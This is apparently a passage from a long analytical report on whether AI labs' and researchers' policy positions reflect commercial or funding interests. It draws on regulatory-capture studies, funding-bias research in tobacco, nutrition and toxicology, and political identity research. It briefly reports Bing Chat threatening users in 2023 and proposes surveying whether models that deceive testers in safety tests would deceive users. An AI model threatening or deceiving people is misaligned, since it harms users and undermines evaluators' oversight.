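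Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

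An AI company should want coordination whether it is worried about safety or only wants to make money. Suppose two labs each spend $50 billion a year racing each other. If both spend $10 billion less, neither falls behind and each saves $10 billion. If only one cuts its spending, it saves $10 billion but loses $20 billion of business to the other. Each lab therefore wants a joint slowdown but refuses to slow down alone, even if neither cares about safety. This fits Stigler's account of industries asking the government to help them restrain competition. A lab that feared a catastrophe would have the same preferences and a further reason to want the agreement.

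The terms a company supports in an agreement could indicate whether it wants a slowdown to protect its lead or because it is worried about danger. A leader protecting its position would prefer rules that froze the current ranking, for example by limiting every company to the same percentage increase in computing power. A company worried about danger should also accept a limit that applied only above a certain level of capability, even though this would let its competitors catch up. Musk supported a slowdown when xAI was behind, which counts against the prediction that only leaders want one.

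Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Nolan reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day but later fell closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, because companies routinely disclose risks to investors to avoid lawsuits. It is slightly better evidence against the idea that Anthropic hides its fears when it needs money.

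On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

Yandle's theory would predict such a break. Baptists and bootleggers can work together while they want the same rule, but a ban on AI that improves itself would threaten Anthropic's business. A sincere disagreement would look much the same, though. Anthropic told Nolan that it wanted a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and others copy the winner, while its critics think its success mainly makes everyone race faster.

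The company could also have drifted away from its former allies without anyone changing their mind. It now has more than 5,000 employees. If 80% of its first 200 recruits joined mainly because of safety, but only 20% of the next 4,800 did, then 1,120 people, or 22% of the staff, would have joined for that reason. They might hold the same views they held in 2021 and still have much less influence. Former employees and others who know the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew.

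### Safety language and regulators

Anthropic's abandoned pledge was one of many voluntary commitments by AI companies. Yew and Judge argue that such commitments can help companies avoid binding laws. They use the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between mechanisms of avoidance, which help a company escape an existing law, and mechanisms of change, which influence future ones. A company can use encryption as a mechanism of avoidance, for instance, by claiming that privacy law doesn't cover data it can't read. Their examples of mechanisms of change include open-source releases and safety evaluations.

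On this account, evaluations help companies in two ways. Companies present them as rigorous enough to reveal when a model has become dangerous, which makes voluntary commitments look sufficient. They also call the science of evaluation "nascent", which is a reason to fund more research before passing laws. That research then makes evaluations look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for voluntary commitments.

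A company may reasonably claim that a test is good enough for its own engineers, who can improve it next week, yet too unsettled for a law that will take years to amend. But if a test isn't reliable enough for a law, the public shouldn't be very reassured when a company relies on it voluntarily. Companies that make both claims could say how accurate a test would have to be before they would accept a law based on it.

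Yew and Judge show, with examples from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that safety language can serve companies' interests. They don't measure how often it succeeds, and they don't claim that safety techniques fail or that their developers are insincere. California's SB 53 is a counterexample because it turned a voluntary practice, publishing a safety framework, into a legal requirement.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. This catalogue of methods is useful, but it can't show how much influence companies have overall, because journalists are more likely to report successful or scandalous lobbying than a meeting that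 achieved nothing.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did.

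Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, and they think this result fits poorly with the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy. Both conclusions are reasonable, but citations are a poor measure of influence. A regulator may give more attention to one unsourced paragraph from Google than to 40 footnotes from a university. Companies can also make their case through trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. The business category also includes many kinds of firms, so it doesn't isolate frontier labs.

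The study found that only 15.6% of the research papers cited in business comments came from the commenter's own organisation, compared with 40.3% in university comments, even though its discussion says that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The 64% figure rests on only 117 citations.

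### When every position looks self-serving

The biggest weakness of explanations based on corporate interest is that they can fit any position a company takes on a law. Abiri, a law professor, argues that deregulation persists partly because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability. Dickinson (2026), also a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technology laws protect established companies, because firms like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to restrain them. A critic who uses both arguments can call a company selfish whether it opposes a law or supports one.

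Each argument may be right about some laws. The problem is choosing between them after seeing what the company did. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to follow its interests or its leaders' convictions. She expects a company that follows its leaders' convictions to support a certain bill 50% of the time. If she expects the same of a company that follows its interests, her estimate of the chance that this company follows its interests stays at 50%, whether it supports or opposes the bill.

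Now suppose that she works out the company's interests in advance and gives a 90% chance that, if it follows them, it will oppose the bill. If it does oppose the bill, the probability that it is following its interests rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%.

If the company supports the bill, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. She can now learn from the company's decision because it could count against her theory.

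Accusations of regulatory capture need the same scrutiny as the positions they are aimed at. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations, particularly those from companies or investors who would benefit from being believed, and cite Andreessen as one example.

Researchers could guard against hindsight bias by dividing the work. One group would estimate how much each bill would cost or earn each company, without knowing the company's position on it. A second group would record the companies' positions. The estimates would then have to predict those positions better than the guess that companies oppose every bill, which would often be right.

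The idea that companies' positions follow their commercial interests can already be tested. Leading companies should lobby for regulatory thresholds low enough to catch smaller developers if they want to raise rivals' costs, or high enough to exempt themselves if they only want to save money. If Meta stops giving models away, it should lose interest in protecting open-weight developers from liability. If Anthropic or OpenAI falls well behind, it should become less keen on a slowdown, and a laggard that takes the lead should become keener. A company that keeps its position after its interests reverse probably holds it for some other reason.

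Anthropic's listing provides another test of whether shareholder pressure affects a company's policy positions. If it does, Anthropic should be less willing than it was before November 2026 to support rules that cost it the same share of its revenue. Comparing its public statements with the amendments it requests in private would show whether any change appeared in both or only one.

The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit may provide the hardest test of whether the companies' positions follow their commercial interests. The evaluators are likely to object eventually to a model that is ready to sell. If the company limits their access or overrules them just before a profitable release, it will be acting as a theory of commercial interest predicts. It would be hard to explain by that theory if the company published the objections and delayed the release while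 its competitors carried on.

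## Funding and conclusions in AI and older industries

Outside evaluators and academics are supposed to check what AI companies say about their products, but many depend on money from those companies or from donors who fear that AI could kill everyone. Researchers in medicine, nutrition and toxicology have spent decades measuring how often experts' conclusions suit their funders, and their results give some idea of what to expect in AI.

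### Tobacco, drugs and soft drinks

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published an analysis of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Differences in the quality of the reviews didn't account for this gap. Reviewers have a lot of freedom to choose which studies to include and how much weight to give each.

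Clinical trials give researchers less freedom, and the gap there is smaller. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined the results of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64% of sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often.

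Cochrane could not attribute the gap to badly run trials. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But a trial could pass these checks and still favor a company's drug by comparing it with too small a dose of a competitor's. Similarly, an AI lab could test a model with too little time or too few tools and accurately report that it did nothing dangerous. The gap could also arise innocently if companies pay for trials of the products they have most reason to think will work.

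Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, took care to keep their own expectations out of the results. They collected 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers classified each article's conclusions without knowing who had written it or paid for it, while another classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, gives the raw numbers for the 35 studies that tested a drink's effects directly. None of the 16 that industry paid for entirely reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance that all seven would fall among those 19 is

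C(19, 7) / C(35, 7) = 50,388 / 6,724,520 ≈ 0.7%,

where C(*n*, 7) is the number of ways to choose seven studies from *n*.

Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high for industry-funded articles as for independent ones. This figure compares odds, not probabilities, so it doesn't mean that industry-funded articles were more than seven times as likely to be favourable, as people sometimes assume. If half of the independent articles favoured a drink, their odds would be 1 to 1 and the odds for industry-funded articles would be 7.61 to 1, so 88% of the industry-funded articles would be favourable. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.27 to 45.73, which corresponds to a range of 56% to 98% in this example.

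Other nutrition research suggests a much smaller effect. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis by Rao in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than other studies, and research on grains accounted for most of the difference. Lesser and colleagues chose drinks partly because their health effects were controversial and the industry was very profitable, so they may have picked a subject where the pressure was unusually strong.

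### Toxicologists, nuclear waste and modified crops

An AI researcher who estimates the chance of a catastrophe is making a judgement from incomplete evidence, much as a toxicologist does when deciding whether a chemical that harms rats will also harm people. Surveys of experts such as toxicologists are therefore a closer comparison than trials are.

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated parts of the survey with 150 Canadian toxicologists in 1993. The table shows how many agreed with two statements about animal tests.

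| Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans (US) | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| The same statement (Canada) | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's (Canada) | 68% | 72% | 68% |

The Canadian toxicologists barely differed on whether animal tests work in general, but they did differ when a test suggested that a chemical was harmful. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version of the American paper (Neil is Kraus's later name), reports that American industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence in animal tests in general than the others did. They were more doubtful only when a test found cancer. Simple distrust of animal tests can't explain that pattern, which resembles the behaviour of the gamers who found fault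 with research when it showed that violent games did harm.

The Canadian result is weak by itself. Even if each group had 60 people, the maximum possible, a 16-point gap would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the American gap was larger, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, also found that those in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than academics did. The same tendency in three countries is unlikely to be due to chance.

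Money is only one possible explanation. Slovic and colleagues point out that industry toxicologists had more experience testing products and working with humans, while academics spent more time on animal research and had less experience assessing risks. Industry toxicologists may also have known of more false alarms, and academics had a professional interest in the value of animal research.

Survey researchers could similarly ask AI researchers whether a model's behaviour in artificial safety tests generally predicts its behaviour in real use, and whether a model that deceives its testers in such a test is likely to deceive real users. If lab staff and academics agreed on the first question but lab staff were much more doubtful on the second, a general opinion of safety tests would not easily explain the gap.

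Comparisons by employer can also mislead when employers hire from different disciplines. Suppose 70% of life scientists and 30% of engineers worry about a technology, wherever they work. If life scientists make up 60% of a university's researchers and 20% of a company's, the rest being engineers, then

university: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%
company: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%.

The university's researchers are more worried by 16 points, although neither employer has made anyone more or less worried. Comparing life scientists with life scientists, and engineers with engineers, would show this.

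In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) examined discipline and employer separately in a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government also saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, in private research laboratories or for federal organisations.

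The theory that people defend their organisation fits the federal scientists better than a simple theory about profit. They didn't own shares in nuclear power, but the federal government produced nuclear waste and had to dispose of it. Selection may also have played a part, because somebody who thought nuclear waste was extremely dangerous might not have applied to a federal weapons laboratory.

The respondents appear to be the same scientists that *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, compared with other groups in Colorado and New Mexico. The share who said permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "extreme" risk or "a lot of risk" was 25% among the scientists, 35% among business association members, 56% among the public and 69% among members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Political ideology was an important predictor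 of how legislators saw the risks but not of how scientists did, so politics probably doesn't fully explain why scientists with different employers saw the risks differently.

Sandia National Laboratories, which worked for the US Department of Energy, paid for this report. The department had an interest in hearing that scientists were calmer than the public. But about two-thirds of the scientists approached took part, a much higher response rate than recent surveys of AI researchers have had.

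Research on genetically modified crops shows how closely scientists' disciplines and employers can overlap. For a study published in 2007, Valborg Kvakkestad and colleagues interviewed 62 scientists and found two main perspectives, one favourable to the crops and one moderately negative that emphasised uncertainty. Every scientist employed in the industry held the favourable view, and no ecologist did. They also found that funding mattered, but if companies hardly ever hire ecologists, it is hard to know what an ecologist would think after a few years of working for one. AI has the same problem if frontier labs hire many engineers and few sociologists.

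Experts have more room to disagree when the evidence is ambiguous. Slovic and colleagues gave the Canadian toxicologists a summary of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence was that it caused cancer. Only eight agreed with the majority of an official panel on all four. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a paper on disputes about risk, argues that scientists' values influence their views of risk most when they work at the limits of their expertise. Forecasting AI catastrophe is a clear example.

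### Industry money in AI research

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They found that 28% of the papers had at least one author who worked for a company. In 2024, the share was more than one in three.

Bosten and Kleinberg also cite a study of 22 million articles from across science, in which 3.7% of authors with a single affiliation worked for a company. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts papers and the other counts people. If every paper had five authors, each with an independent 3.7% chance of working for a company, then

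1 − 0.963⁵ ≈ 17%

of papers would have at least one company author. NLP would still be above that level, but not by nearly as much as a comparison of 28% with 3.7% suggests.

The count also treats every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper is about. It would include a Google employee's paper on Finnish grammar, but not a paper on the dangers of Google's models by a professor with a large Google grant, unless she listed the company as an affiliation.

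*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can influence research without fraud. They can keep unwelcome results private, publish flattering ones, limit outsiders' access to data, and choose convenient methods. Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of benefits to users' well-being. Meta and outside researchers later studied the 2020 US election and found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform (p = 0.015), but they classed the result as not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction is good practice, but the lenient threshold in the earlier study is harder to defend.

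Companies can also change the balance of published research by choosing whom to fund, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". Suppose 100 researchers publish one study each a year. Half of them use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and the other half use one that finds it 20% of the time, so 40% of all studies find harm. A company then funds only the second half, who triple their output. Now 60 of 200 studies find harm, or 30%. No researcher has changed her mind or her methods, so asking the researchers whether money had influenced their conclusions would not reveal the effect.

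In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), 17 researchers argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, say that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024, the article gained a disclaimer that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider this inadequate, because readers still can't see who has which tie.

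The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, because a policymaker deciding how far to trust an article needs to know whether its authors own AI companies. But the accusation doesn't show that the article is wrong, and the critics don't accuse the other 12 authors, who reached the same conclusions, of hiding anything. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with those that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. Honest scientists also ask for more evidence, so the request alone doesn't show that somebody is stalling. A better sign is whether the person asking will say what evidence would be enough, and the critics do complain that the article's proposed milestones are too vague to meet.

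The critics also have professional interests. They want governments to adopt policies that produce more evidence about AI's risks, which would create work for people who study those risks.

Neither of the two broader studies measures how much funding changes AI researchers' conclusions about safety. Bosten and Kleinberg counted affiliations and suggested that future research could compare authors' papers from before and after they joined a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues gave examples and mechanisms but didn't estimate an average effect.

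A study modelled on the one about drinks would be fairly easy to run. One team would remove names and funders from AI safety papers and judge how alarming their conclusions were, and another would classify their funding. If 50% of one group's papers and 65% of the other's reached alarming conclusions, about 180 papers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would have to compare papers on the same questions, since labs and philanthropists probably fund different kinds of work.

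### Philanthropic money

Research on extinction risk also has sponsors with strong views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on non-profits and grants to urge elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate, mentioned earlier, is more than $1 billion, but she may have counted different organisations or a different period.

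Some of the money now pays for publicity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online video makers required 60% of participants' output to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. The condition did not specify what the videos should conclude. Hank Green's science channel made a video sponsored by ControlAI, but Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

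Green has other sources of income, so he can disagree with a sponsor more safely than a researcher whose whole salary comes from one foundation. The newspaper's account covers who gave money and what it paid for, but doesn't compare the conclusions of researchers who received it with those of similar researchers who didn't.

Donors and their grantees also have different interests. A drinks company loses sales if researchers find its product harmful, but a donor who learns that AI is less dangerous than she feared loses no income and can fund work on malaria instead. She may be embarrassed if she has been warning people for years, but the staff of the non-profit she supports could lose their jobs. A sincere donor might therefore want an honest answer more than her grantees do.

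Even an open-minded donor can distort the balance of research by choosing which researchers to fund. In the earlier example, suppose a donor who worries about AI funds only the researchers whose method finds harm 60% of the time, and they triple their output. The share of all studies that find harm rises from 40% to 50%. Agreement among those researchers then looks like growing evidence of danger, although only the number of studies has changed.

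Lesser and colleagues argue that financial interests are worse than other sources of bias because other biases tend to cancel out. Scientists can build careers by defending a theory or by debunking it, whereas a sponsor's money always biases research in the same direction. But other biases cancel out only if someone is willing to fund the debunkers. If most of the money for research on extinction risk comes from people who already fear extinction, researchers who think the risk is exaggerated may struggle to build careers in the field by arguing that. They could still find work at universities, though, and AI companies and investors can afford to support them.

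The collapse of FTX in November 2022 could help test whether funding affects conclusions about AI risk. Its Future Fund had made grants for work on AI risk, and recipients who were still owed money lost it for reasons unrelated to their conclusions. Researchers could compare what those recipients wrote before and after the collapse. ChatGPT was released the same month and changed many people's views of AI, so the study would also need a comparison group whose funding hadn't changed.

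### How far the comparison goes

Experts' conclusions correlate with who funds or employs them in so many fields that it would be surprising if AI were an exception. But the effect varies too much, even within nutrition, to predict its size in AI.

The direction of the funding effect may not carry over from older industries to AI either. Tobacco companies consistently benefited when people thought smoking was safe, whereas AI companies might gain or lose from warnings of extinction. Leaders of AI companies have also said publicly that their products could kill everyone, which tobacco executives did not do. But a company that is open about a distant danger can still withhold information about a present one. Microsoft fixed the problem after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023 but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong.

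The biggest difference is that medical researchers can check their conclusions against outcomes. Cochrane's ratios show only that sponsored and independent studies disagree, but other researchers can repeat a drug trial and see whether patients recover. Evidence on passive smoking eventually showed that the reviewers with tobacco ties were wrong. Now suppose that lab-funded researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% and donor-funded researchers put it at 20%. The gap might show that money or selection had affected at least one group, but the best estimate could still be 1%, 12% or 40%. Reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would favour the lower forecast by a ratio of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by a ratio of 4, but people might not survive to use that evidence.

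Researchers can already test some narrower questions, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A lab and a donor who disagree on such a question could each pay a team to test the model and agree in advance to publish both sets of results. Cochrane's findings suggest that checking each team's work for errors would not be enough, because the drug companies' trials mostly passed the standard checks. Each team should also have to run the tests the other chose.

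## How professional identity differs from ethnic and political identity

An AI researcher can change employers within a few weeks, whereas people can rarely change their ethnic group and many party supporters keep the same loyalty for life. Much of what political scientists know about group loyalty comes from research on race and party, so it may not apply to people whose group is a company or a research field. The table shows how the three kinds of identity usually differ in the United States, where most of the research took place.

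| | Professional or organisational | Ethnic or racial | Political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people become members | Training and a job offer | Birth, and how other people classify them | Often upbringing, sometimes a later choice |
| Cost of leaving | Pay, shares, specialised skills, some friends | Leaving is usually impossible | No direct financial cost, but sometimes friends or family harmony |
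| Visibility to outsiders | Low in the street, high on a CV | Often high | Low unless people announce it |
| Transmission in families | Weak | Strong | Fairly strong |
| Issues covered | Those that affect the work | Those that affect how the group lives and how others treat it | Almost every public issue |
| What keeps members in line | Employers, funders and colleagues who control careers | Social pressure and a shared need for protection | Signals from party leaders, media and friends |
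| How group interest leads to a position | Through pay, shares and demand for members' expertise | Through discrimination and shared economic conditions | Through winning elections, which benefits the whole party |

Adults choose their jobs, so selection is a more likely explanation for differences of opinion between professions than between ethnic groups. AI researchers often choose an employer partly because of their views on AI, whereas Black and white Americans who disagree about a policy did not choose their race because of their opinions. Parties fall in between, since people choose a party that shares their views and also adopt views from the party they already support.

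Professional identity also covers fewer subjects than ethnic or political identity does. Knowing that someone works at a frontier lab may help predict her views on legal liability for AI companies, but it shouldn't help much with her views on abortion, once we allow for her age, education and home city.

Loyalty to an employer doesn't require agreement with it. In 1989, the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael distinguished identifying with an organisation from sharing its values. A researcher can take criticism of Anthropic personally and still think its strategy is wrong. Ashforth and Mael expected people to identify more strongly with organisations that are prestigious, distinctive and have obvious rivals. The frontier labs fit this description, so their staff might become very loyal within a few years. But a safety researcher may identify more with her team than with the company,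 and loyalty to the team could make her more critical of her employer.

### Linked fate

Ethnic identity can affect political views through linked fate, the belief that what happens to one's group will affect one's own life. In *Behind the mule* (1994), the political scientist Michael Dawson used this idea to explain why Black Americans had remained politically united even as the Black middle class grew. Many of his colleagues would have expected richer and poorer Black voters to diverge politically.

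Dawson argued that race still affected the opportunities of most Black Americans, including well-off ones. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of housing segregation, which affects schools and property values and so contributes to the racial wealth gap. A Black lawyer could therefore use the interests of Black Americans as a rough guide to her own, which is easier than working out how every bill would affect her. *Behind the Mule* (1995), a review of Dawson's book, notes that most of the data came from a telephone survey of 1,150 Black adults in the 1980s.

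Later research has complicated this account. Gay, Hochschild and White (2016), in *Americans' Belief in Linked Fate*, cite a 2012 election survey in which 65% of Black respondents, 62% of white respondents and 52% of Latinos thought their lives depended at least partly on what happened to their racial or ethnic group. In the authors' own national survey, people felt as much linked fate with their class as with their race, and those who felt it with one group tended to feel it with others. Linked fate was rarely associated with political views. Since large majorities also feel linked fate with "other people in this country", the standard question may partly measure a general sense of connection to others.

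Shares give lab employees a more literal kind of linked fate. If a company's value falls by 20%, so does the value of every employee's stake. An engineer who can't work out how a bill would affect her could reasonably use its effect on the company as a guide. But she could quickly end this link by selling her shares, whereas people can't opt out of exposure to racial discrimination.

A useful survey would ask lab staff whether they feel that their fate depends on that of their employer, their profession, their country and humanity, then check whether the answer about the employer predicted views on AI rules better than the other answers did. Asking only about the employer would not be enough, because Gay and colleagues' results suggest that many staff would say yes, and might say the same about the other groups.

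### Party loyalty

Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler compared party loyalty to religious affiliation in *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002). On their account, people have a picture of what Democrats and Republicans are like, and support the party whose members seem more like themselves. They usually stay loyal through recessions and changes of leader. Other political scientists think voters keep track of how well each party governs and leave their party when it disappoints them.

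Party loyalty has also become more hostile. Shanto Iyengar and his colleagues compared surveys that asked Americans how they would feel if their child married a supporter of the other party. In 1960, about 5% said they would be displeased. In 2010, about half of Republicans and a third of Democrats said they would be unhappy.

Lilliana Mason, in *Uncivil Agreement* (2018), argued that much of this hostility arose because party had come to line up with race, religion and ideology. When someone's neighbours, church and party are all on the same side, an election defeat feels like a defeat for all of them. Mason found that people whose identities lined up this way were angrier at their opponents, even if their policy views were moderate.

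AI researchers often have conflicting identities. A safety researcher at OpenAI may own equity in the company and share an office with people whose work she thinks is reckless. If Mason is right, she should feel less hostility towards the other camp than someone whose employer, friends and online followers all belong to the same camp.

### Self-interest and public opinion

Around 1990, David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed research on American public opinion and concluded that self-interest usually had little effect on it. Party loyalty and general values predicted opinions better. The main exceptions were issues in which people had a large and clear stake, such as property tax cuts for homeowners.

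Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, argue that researchers concluded self-interest has little effect on political attitudes largely because they defined it too narrowly. In ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, they point out that roughly three-quarters of unemployed Americans think the government should provide a decent standard of living for the unemployed, compared with less than half of full-time workers. Over half of the unemployed want more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of full-time workers.

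Weeden and Kurzban also question the usual distinction between self-interest and group interest. An unemployed person who supports unemployment benefits helps strangers as well as herself, and so does a member of a religious minority who opposes discrimination. Researchers usually call the first motive self-interest and the second group interest, though both people gain in the same way. They prefer the term "inclusive interests", which also covers benefits to friends and allies, benefits that come later, and the freedom to live as one likes.

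The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Rejoinder to Weeden*, objects that they should allow for differences in ideology. Suppose that 75% of the unemployed and 45% of workers want higher benefits, but that 75% of the unemployed are liberals, compared with 40% of workers. The figures might then break down like this:

| | Unemployed who want higher benefits | Workers who want higher benefits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
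| Liberals | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Conservatives | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Everyone | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

Caplan could say that ideology accounted for much of the 30-point gap. Weeden and Kurzban could reply that losing a job had made some people liberal, so comparing people with the same ideology would hide part of the effect of self-interest. Following people before and after they lose their jobs would help settle this.

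In his review of their book, *Conspiracy Theory*, Caplan also objects that an interest can be too small to explain the behavior attributed to it. He imagines people who volunteer at a soup kitchen every week and get one free lunch at McDonald's each year. The lunch is a real benefit, but it can't explain 52 days of work. Critics of AI safety researchers sometimes make this mistake when they point to a grant and ignore the much higher salary the same person could earn at a lab.

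Equity can give an employee of a frontier lab a large financial stake in AI policy. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and owns shares worth $5 million. If she expected a pause to reduce the company's value by 10%, she would expect it to cost her $500,000, more than a year's pay. Few laws affect an ordinary voter's wealth so much. Sears and Funk's finding that self-interest usually has little influence on people's views is therefore weak evidence that it has little influence on hers.

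Her stake also has to be clear. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a licensing law would reduce the company's value by 10% and a 40% chance that it would raise the value by 10%, because it would hurt rivals more. The expected change is

0.6 × (−10%) + 0.4 × 10% = −2%,

a loss of $100,000. If she swapped the two probabilities, she would expect to gain $100,000 instead. Even an engineer who cared only about money might not know whether to support the law.

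If Sears and Funk are right, equity should affect lab staff's views most on pauses and delayed releases, whose financial costs are obvious. It should affect their views less on licensing, and least on the probability of extinction, which has no clear connection to the share price. Weeden and Kurzban would expect interests to affect a wider range of opinions, because staff also have jobs, status and friendships to protect.

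### What technology founders want from government

In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) tried to separate interests from convictions among people who had founded or run technology companies. They surveyed a random sample in February 2017 and received 691 replies, a response rate of 16%. Most of the American respondents were millionaires.

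Narrow self-interest should lead rich founders to oppose both higher taxes and tighter regulation. It explained their views on taxes poorly, since 83% supported higher taxes on people who make more than $1 million a year. Their views on labour fit self-interest better, as 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. When asked to choose among four combinations of tax and regulation policies, 60% of founders wanted the government to tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes but not to regulate business tightly, compared with 35% of Democratic donors and 21% of Republican donors.

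Interest could still explain the difference, because a higher tax leaves a founder rich, whereas a new regulation could close her company. Broockman and colleagues therefore tested whether founders would defend businesses outside their own industry. They asked a random half of their respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among the public, most Democrats and most Republicans thought the florists' practice was unfair.

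Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies, and the gap was about as large as it was for drones and self-driving cars. Broockman and colleagues then surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Computer science students supported regulation less than biology students did, even before they had companies to protect. This suggests that people who are less supportive of regulation are more likely to become founders, although a student who plans to start a company may already be thinking of her future profits.

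The florist question rules out loyalty to the technology industry better than it rules out the interests of business owners. Founders in every industry set prices and employ people, so a general belief that companies should be free to do both still serves their interests. Explaining people's opposition to regulation by a "predisposition" in favour of markets can also easily be circular. Weeden and Kurzban have made this criticism of personality theories of politics, according to Pacific Standard's *Tell Us What You Really Think*. Broockman and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring views on prices and entrepreneurs separately, but these views are still close to the opinions they want to explain.

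A similar test would work for AI lab staff. Researchers could ask them whether drug companies should need approval before selling a drug, and whether labs should need approval before releasing a model. Staff who oppose both rules probably dislike regulation in general. Those who accept the rule only for drugs may be protecting their employer, or may have good reasons to think that AI is different. If academics who know as much about AI accept both rules, it becomes more likely that these staff are protecting their employer. Researchers could also ask safety advocates about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, to see whether they favour caution in general or only in their own field.

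### American voters and AI

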